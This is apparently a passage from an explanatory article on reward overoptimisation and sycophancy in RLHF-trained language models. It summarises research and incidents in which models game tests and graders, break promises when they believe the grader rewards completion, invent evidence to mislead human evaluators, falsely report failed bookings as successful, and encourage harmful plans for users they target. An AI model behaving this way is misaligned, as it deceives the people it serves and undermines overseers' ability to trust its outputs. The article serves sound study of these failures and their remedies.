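To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia as the gold standard. A 4-billion-parameter policy generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, had each proxy pick the best of N answers, and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any N.

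For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log *M*, the predicted form, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. However, log *M* explained 99.0%, so the data could hardly distinguish it from √log *M*. With noiseless labels, the advantage of √log *M* was clearer for the larger proxies. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, log *M* fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy. The experiment is strong evidence for steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

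If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would increase it by 12%, and going from there to a million would add another 10%. Each tenfold increase in data raises the useful divergence by about 2.3. A developer who collects ten times as many ratings may gain nothing from them if the divergence limit stays the same, but raising the limit by much more than that risks overoptimisation.

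These figures probably don't apply to every way of collecting ratings. Aouad and colleagues increased *M* in the experiment by adding new prompts, so the result doesn't show what more labels on the same prompts would do. Their proof assumes that the developer picks the pairs before knowing anything about the answers' quality. Collecting new ratings of an improved policy's answers violates that assumption, because those answers tend to be better than average. The experiment used best-of-N and a method that reweights sampled answers to imitate the ideal solution, but didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning. A model supplied all the ratings.

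### OpenAI's goblins

Overoptimisation can give a deployed product strange habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. It found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

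The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. That personality, "Nerdy", had instructions to be playful and enthusiastic. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. Nobody had intended the reward to favor these words, but a creature metaphor is one way to be playful, and the reward overvalued it.

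The habit also spread to settings where this reward did not apply. As mentions rose during training under the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then spread the habit further. Rewarded answers contained the tic, the model produced it more often, and some of the model's answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

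OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them to Codex, its coding agent. The audit gives good evidence that the reward favoured creature words, but the evidence for how they spread is more circumstantial, because OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the words disappeared.

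*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology to describe how such habits grow. The change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training changes each answer's probability. If 4% of answers mention a creature and an update makes those answers 1.5 times as likely on average, the share rises to 6%, whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or something else those answers had in common. The equation describes the growth but doesn't explain why the update favoured those answers.

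In one experiment, a small model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. A mechanical check accurately rewarded it only for right answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Following hints had earned more reward in training than guessing among four options, and the model kept following them when doing so no longer helped.

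### Which remedies work?

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, and the curves suggest it can keep most of the gain. But a developer can't find the peak from the proxy reward, which keeps rising past it. The developer has to compare checkpoints by a better standard, such as human ratings or a stronger judge, often enough to notice the decline. Some of the DPO policies peaked so early that a check at the end of the first pass would have missed their best versions.

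A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose three reward models give a sound answer 3, 2 and 2.5, and a flawed answer 10, 1 and 0. Averaging the scores favors the flawed answer, 3.7 to 2.5, while taking the lowest score favors the sound one, 2 to 0. Taking the lowest score is a pessimistic method because it penalizes answers on which the reward models disagree. It fails if all three overrate the same thing, which is likely when they were trained on the same labels.

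The evidence for ensembles and pessimistic scoring is broadly favourable. Aouad and colleagues cite research finding that both can reduce overoptimisation, though one study concluded that ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking. They also cite a proof that a policy trained on ordinary fitted scores can fail where one trained on pessimistic scores succeeds, provided that the comparisons cover the relevant answers. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak test, the reward model preferred harmful answers much less often when they used the low end of its scores. However, pessimism also lowers the scores of good answers that are unfamiliar.

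Fresh ratings deal with the cause more directly, since they correct the reward model on the answers the policy now writes. Using their formula, Gao and colleagues estimated that if a developer splits the same total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and refits the reward model before each one, the gold reward ends up β*d* ln *k* higher than with a single round. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and *d* = 4, a single round gains 2.6 and four rounds gain 4.0. Doubling the number of rounds always adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. These gains are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the constants stay the same in every round. The calculation also predicts no improvement in the losses from ordinary noise, which affect α. The human comparison by Ziegler and colleagues supports the general idea that fresh ratings help, at least for summaries.

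Constraints work best against a flaw the developer already knows about, as with Nvidia's length correction. A general limit on divergence also covers unknown flaws, but it restricts useful changes as much as harmful ones, and in Gao's experiment it did no better than stopping early. Developers can also give a doubtful reward less weight, which was enough to keep Meta's chatbot, trained to earn heart reactions, from repeatedly saying goodbye.

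Mixing in verifiable rewards protects the skills that a program can check. When Lanchantin and colleagues put mathematics problems in every batch, the policy didn't lose mathematical accuracy as it had when trained on chat alone. The experiment didn't test whether the policy could train for longer against the chat reward model before its answers got worse. Checking arithmetic also can't correct a chat reward model that gives higher scores to answers that mention goblins.

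Policies can exploit mechanical checks too, for instance by making a program pass its tests without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security startup Gray Swan measured how often current agents cheat this way across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%. Models from several other companies, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates above 10%. The low rates show that training on such checks doesn't inevitably lead to cheating, but they don't show which change in training reduced it.

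### Models that learn what the grader wants

A policy can exploit flaws in its reward model by trial and error, without knowing that a reward exists. A capable model might also work out that something is grading it and aim for a good grade. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The grader can be a learned reward model, a mechanical check or anything else that scores the model's output. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

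The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. For the other, the documents reversed these preferences. They used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its prompt may infer that it is being tested. Each copy was then given a coding task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

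They applied this method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capability.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour. When it believed instead that the grader rewards honesty, that belief made it keep its promises.

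A second test used coding style, where less was at stake. The documents claimed, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks and users did not. Across 14 evaluations, the checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often as training went on. The results changed much less when the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties, such as users and developers. This suggests that training increased the model's attention to graders in particular, rather than its response to documents in general. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

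None of the o3 checkpoints had received safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They also come from a single training run, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. One small replication can't show whether the effect needs more training or a more capable model than Olmo 3, or depends on details of the method.

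*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, provides a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait, such as reward-seeking, more common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that variety makes reward-seeking more likely, and that with enough of it, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

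Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. If they all come from one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can be reinforced by all 1,000. If 10 come from each of 100 kinds of task, each specialised trick can be reinforced by only 10, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced by all 1,000. Variety gives this habit an advantage only if it transfers, so that a model that learns to think about the grader in one environment also does so in others. A sincere effort to do what the user asked also works in many environments, so variety alone doesn't determine which of the two will spread. Flawed rewards favour reward-seeking, because pleasing the grader can then score higher than honest work.

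A reward-seeking policy would also make overoptimisation harder to predict. Gao and colleagues' policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the researchers warned that their curves might not hold for policies that could. Such a policy could work out what the reward model overrates and write that on its first attempt, rather than finding the one overrated answer in 1,000 by chance.

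## Do ratings teach models to please people instead of serving them?

Ratings can teach models to please people, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, or merely looks right, over a correct one. Training on their ratings makes such answers more common. In the datasets researchers have examined, the average preference for agreement is weak, but it is much stronger for some kinds of prompt, and a policy can learn to please people on those prompts.

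### Accurate predictions of misleading ratings

Suppose the panicking presenter shares slides that contain a serious mistake and asks whether they are ready. One answer praises the slides, and the other points out the mistake. If 60% of raters prefer the praise, a reward model that predicts 60% has made no error. People's ratings can then keep rising while the answers get worse. By contrast, when a policy exploits a badly fitted reward model, people eventually notice that they dislike the answers.

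Agreement is sycophantic only when it costs the person something. If the slides were good, the right answer would be to say so.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human ratings. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

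To see whether ratings encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well each answer matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model predicted the labellers' choices from these features 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and labellers also favoured truthful answers.

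The next test used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and kept the one a reward model rated most persuasive. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this false answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test deliberately difficult by using the most persuasive of thousands of false answers and not letting crowdworkers look anything up.

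Best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured. But two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning: tailoring feedback to what the user liked, and repeating the user's mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be its only source. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversations the reward model scored, best-of-N selected less sycophantic answers. This suggests that the reward model could often identify the truthful answer but scored it too low.

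### Where the preference for agreement is strong

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three public datasets for the same preference. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human graders on 92% of a sample. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

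| | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers acting as users | Users who wrote the prompts | Annotators in five countries |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement also concerned true claims, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues reject the idea that raters generally reward flattery. The exception is Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where users strongly favoured answers that agreed with their own mistaken claims about morality and relationships. A reward model can learn to reward agreement on those prompts even if the average preference for agreement is low. Ratings that rightly favour agreement may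 also teach the model to score agreeable answers highly in general. The researchers did not train any models on these datasets, so the size of either effect is unknown.

People in a personal dispute have reason to like being told they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects them in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or didn't. Those who talked to the sycophantic version were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which about 1,600 people imagined themselves in disputes where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong.

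In all three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward answers that made people's judgement worse. The experiments measured what people said they intended to do, not whether they later apologised. Some participants may also have been right in the real disputes.

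### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a bias in the ratings makes a policy more sycophantic. In the slides example, 60% of raters prefer the praise and 40% want the mistake pointed out, so the fitted score for the praise is 0.41 higher. Suppose the policy praises the slides 20% of the time before training. In the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, that share rises to 27% if β, the weight on KL divergence, is 1, and to 94% if β is 0.1.

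The change also depends on the starting policy. If that policy never praises flawed slides, training has no such praise to amplify. A model that is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes is therefore less likely to learn to flatter users.

Real answers vary in quality, so a majority preference for agreement is not enough to predict the result of training. When training changes the policy only slightly, the result depends on the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers. Suppose raters favour praise by 60 to 40 in nine out of ten pairings with a correction, but favour the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average gap in log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so light training would make praise less common. Stronger training can reverse this because it depends more on the highest-scoring answers, and a few extremely persuasive sycophantic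 answers may outweigh many ordinary corrections.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. A developer who looked only at the overall average would therefore miss the increase in sycophancy on a large minority of prompts.

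### Answers that mislead their evaluators

An answer can also please a rater by looking more correct than it is. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF produces such answers. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after, without knowing which were which. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

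The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to similar questions and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

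| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After the model was trained with the specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing because each question had two possible answers.

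The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. Evaluators were more likely to catch the untrained model's mistake because its code was clearer.

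Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This means the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The exact rates probably don't apply to current models, which are much more capable than the 7-billion-parameter ones in the experiment. The time limits also made checking hard, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes. But paid labellers and users are often in a hurry too, and as models take on harder work, even a careful person may not have time to check it.

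### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

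OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

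This can happen without any change to the main reward. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while a thumbs reward scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the main reward has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs reward 0.1, the frank answer wins by 0.7. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It said that each change had looked beneficial on its own but might have contributed to the problem. It didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

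The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. It weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable user data and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

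The A/B test compared versions partly by users' thumbs ratings and preferences, so it wasn't an independent check on a model trained on thumbs ratings.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some versions to volunteers first and explain updates more fully.

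### Simulated users who reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play the users, because it would be unethical to train a chatbot on vulnerable people's ratings just to see whether it learned to harm them. The policy, Llama 3 8B, answered the simulated users and received ratings. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated this process several times. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad.

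In one setting, a booking tool failed, but the simulated user couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when told about it. The policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked for support with harmful plans, such as returning to drug use, and liked answers that encouraged them. The policy learned to encourage these plans, although it started as a safety-trained model.

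Few real people would reward a model for encouraging harmful plans, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the policy learned to identify them from background details in the conversation. It encouraged those users' harmful plans and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

The small size of this group offers little protection because the policy can give different people different answers. Suppose a harmful answer scores 1 with the 2% and −1 with everyone else, while a sound answer scores 0 with everyone. Giving everyone the harmful answer yields an average score of −0.96. Giving it only to the 2%, and the sound answer to everyone else, yields 0.02, which is higher than the 0 from giving everyone the sound answer.

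Paid labelling is less exposed to this kind of targeting because the policy usually has no information about the labeller who will judge its answer. It can therefore exploit only weaknesses that many labellers share. Labellers are more exposed when they rate their own conversations, as they did in Anthropic's early project, because their messages can reveal something about them.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix in standard safety data, which had little effect on the harmful behaviour even when it made up 75% of the training data. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before the policy could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking task, the policy stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them, for example by questioning whether they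 really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change after the harmful training, and they didn't change at all when 2% of users were affected. Adding safety data improved some scores, but the targeted harm remained. The policy's written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the problem either, because it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

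Simulated users can show how training responds to a given pattern of ratings, but not how common that pattern is among real users. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm, and they described one setting as unrealistic. They also made the susceptible users easy to identify by giving them traits such as gullibility, although the policy still learned to target them without those descriptions. Real users who reward harmful answers may make up less than 2% of users, or be harder to recognise from what they write. The booking result depends less on such assumptions, because anyone who can't see an error may give a good rating to a false report of success.

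### What users know that labellers don't

Users often know things about their needs that no labeller could. A user preparing a talk knows how long it is, what the audience expects and whether earlier advice helped. A labeller has to guess, using guidelines written before anyone had seen the prompt. HelpSteer3's guidelines also told labellers to skip requests for medical, legal and financial advice, which are among the questions that matter most to users.

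A paid rating may not express a real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes labellers who have no opinion about a routine exchange but must still choose an answer, and others who interpret "helpful" differently. Under time pressure, labellers may also judge by surface features. An "unsure" option would reduce forced choices, but it wouldn't help labellers know what the user needed.

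Ratings from users can also help a model adapt to different people. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI still described thumbs data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it discovered the problem. User feedback can therefore help a developer find faults even if it would make a poor reward.

### Changing who rates, and when

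Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy would fall if someone other than the prompt's author rated the answer. They reason that people who hold the misconception in a prompt tend to favour answers that repeat it, and the prompt's author always holds it. The high figure for mistaken moral claims on Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts, fits the conjecture. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, and Anthropic's crowdworkers also rated their own conversations without showing as strong a preference.

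An independent rater has less reason to want flattery but may know no more than the user. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study hadn't asked the questions, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators were paid extra for accuracy, yet both groups often accepted false answers. Raters therefore need more time, relevant expertise and access to evidence. The improvement when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness shows how much accurate checking could help, although they had answer keys and full sets of tests, which many tasks lack. Skywork's labellers improved the reward model most when they could search the web, run code and consult chatbots.

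Language models can replace human raters, but their instructions may reintroduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validated the user's views. The researchers then trained small models with 20 such rubrics and with 20 that favoured the opposite values. Models trained with the first set agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the second set. The gap is small, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. Rubrics for randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

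Another approach keeps the same raters but waits until they know the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. For example, a customer might require a television with 8K resolution and have to ask the assistant which televisions offer it. If the customer rates the conversation immediately, the assistant can earn a high score by falsely saying that a television meets the requirement. With hindsight feedback, the customer rates the conversation only after making a decision and learning whether the product was suitable.

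Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A large language model played the customer, chose a product, saw the result and compared two versions of the service. The simulated result depended on the product's actual features, so the assistant couldn't improve its rating by raising false hopes. The researchers trained one assistant on these ratings and another on immediate ratings, then tested both with 200 people.

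| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The two assistants looked equally good in ratings given immediately after the conversation, so a developer using only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one.

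This is strong evidence for hindsight feedback where the outcome is clear and easy to simulate, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The effects of advice about leaving a job or confronting a friend may take months to appear, and a simulator would have to guess them. The simulator's mistakes would affect the ratings, even if the assistant couldn't influence those mistakes.

In its first post, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. If satisfaction is measured by return visits, this could still reward flattery, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic model. Meta's researchers chose hearts partly because hearts predicted return visits, and the resulting rewards still made the chatbot worse in some ways. Asking users later whether the advice worked would be more informative, but only if they knew by then.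 Someone who followed a chatbot's advice not to apologise to a friend may never learn whether an apology would have helped, and may remain satisfied with the chatbot.

### Testing for sycophancy separately

A separate test can catch sycophancy that users' ratings hide, but the results depend on the test cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test counts agreement as a failure only if the user's claim called for correction, so a model can't do well by contradicting everyone. It also varies how open the user seems to disagreement. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when users seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it. A test that included only open-minded users would therefore understate most models' sycophancy.

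The test also needs to include what a deployed model knows about its user. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Nobody retrained the models between the two conditions, so personalisation can increase sycophancy without any new ratings. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The profile test used synthetic users and profiles, so its figures don't measure how often real users receive such answers.

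Developers can also run a sycophancy detector during training and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the slides example it is 0.41, which cancels the raters' preference for praise. They didn't train a policy with this penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The developer has to know which prompts contain false beliefs. The detector also has to catch agreement that an answer only implies, because otherwise the policy can learn to flatter people more subtly.
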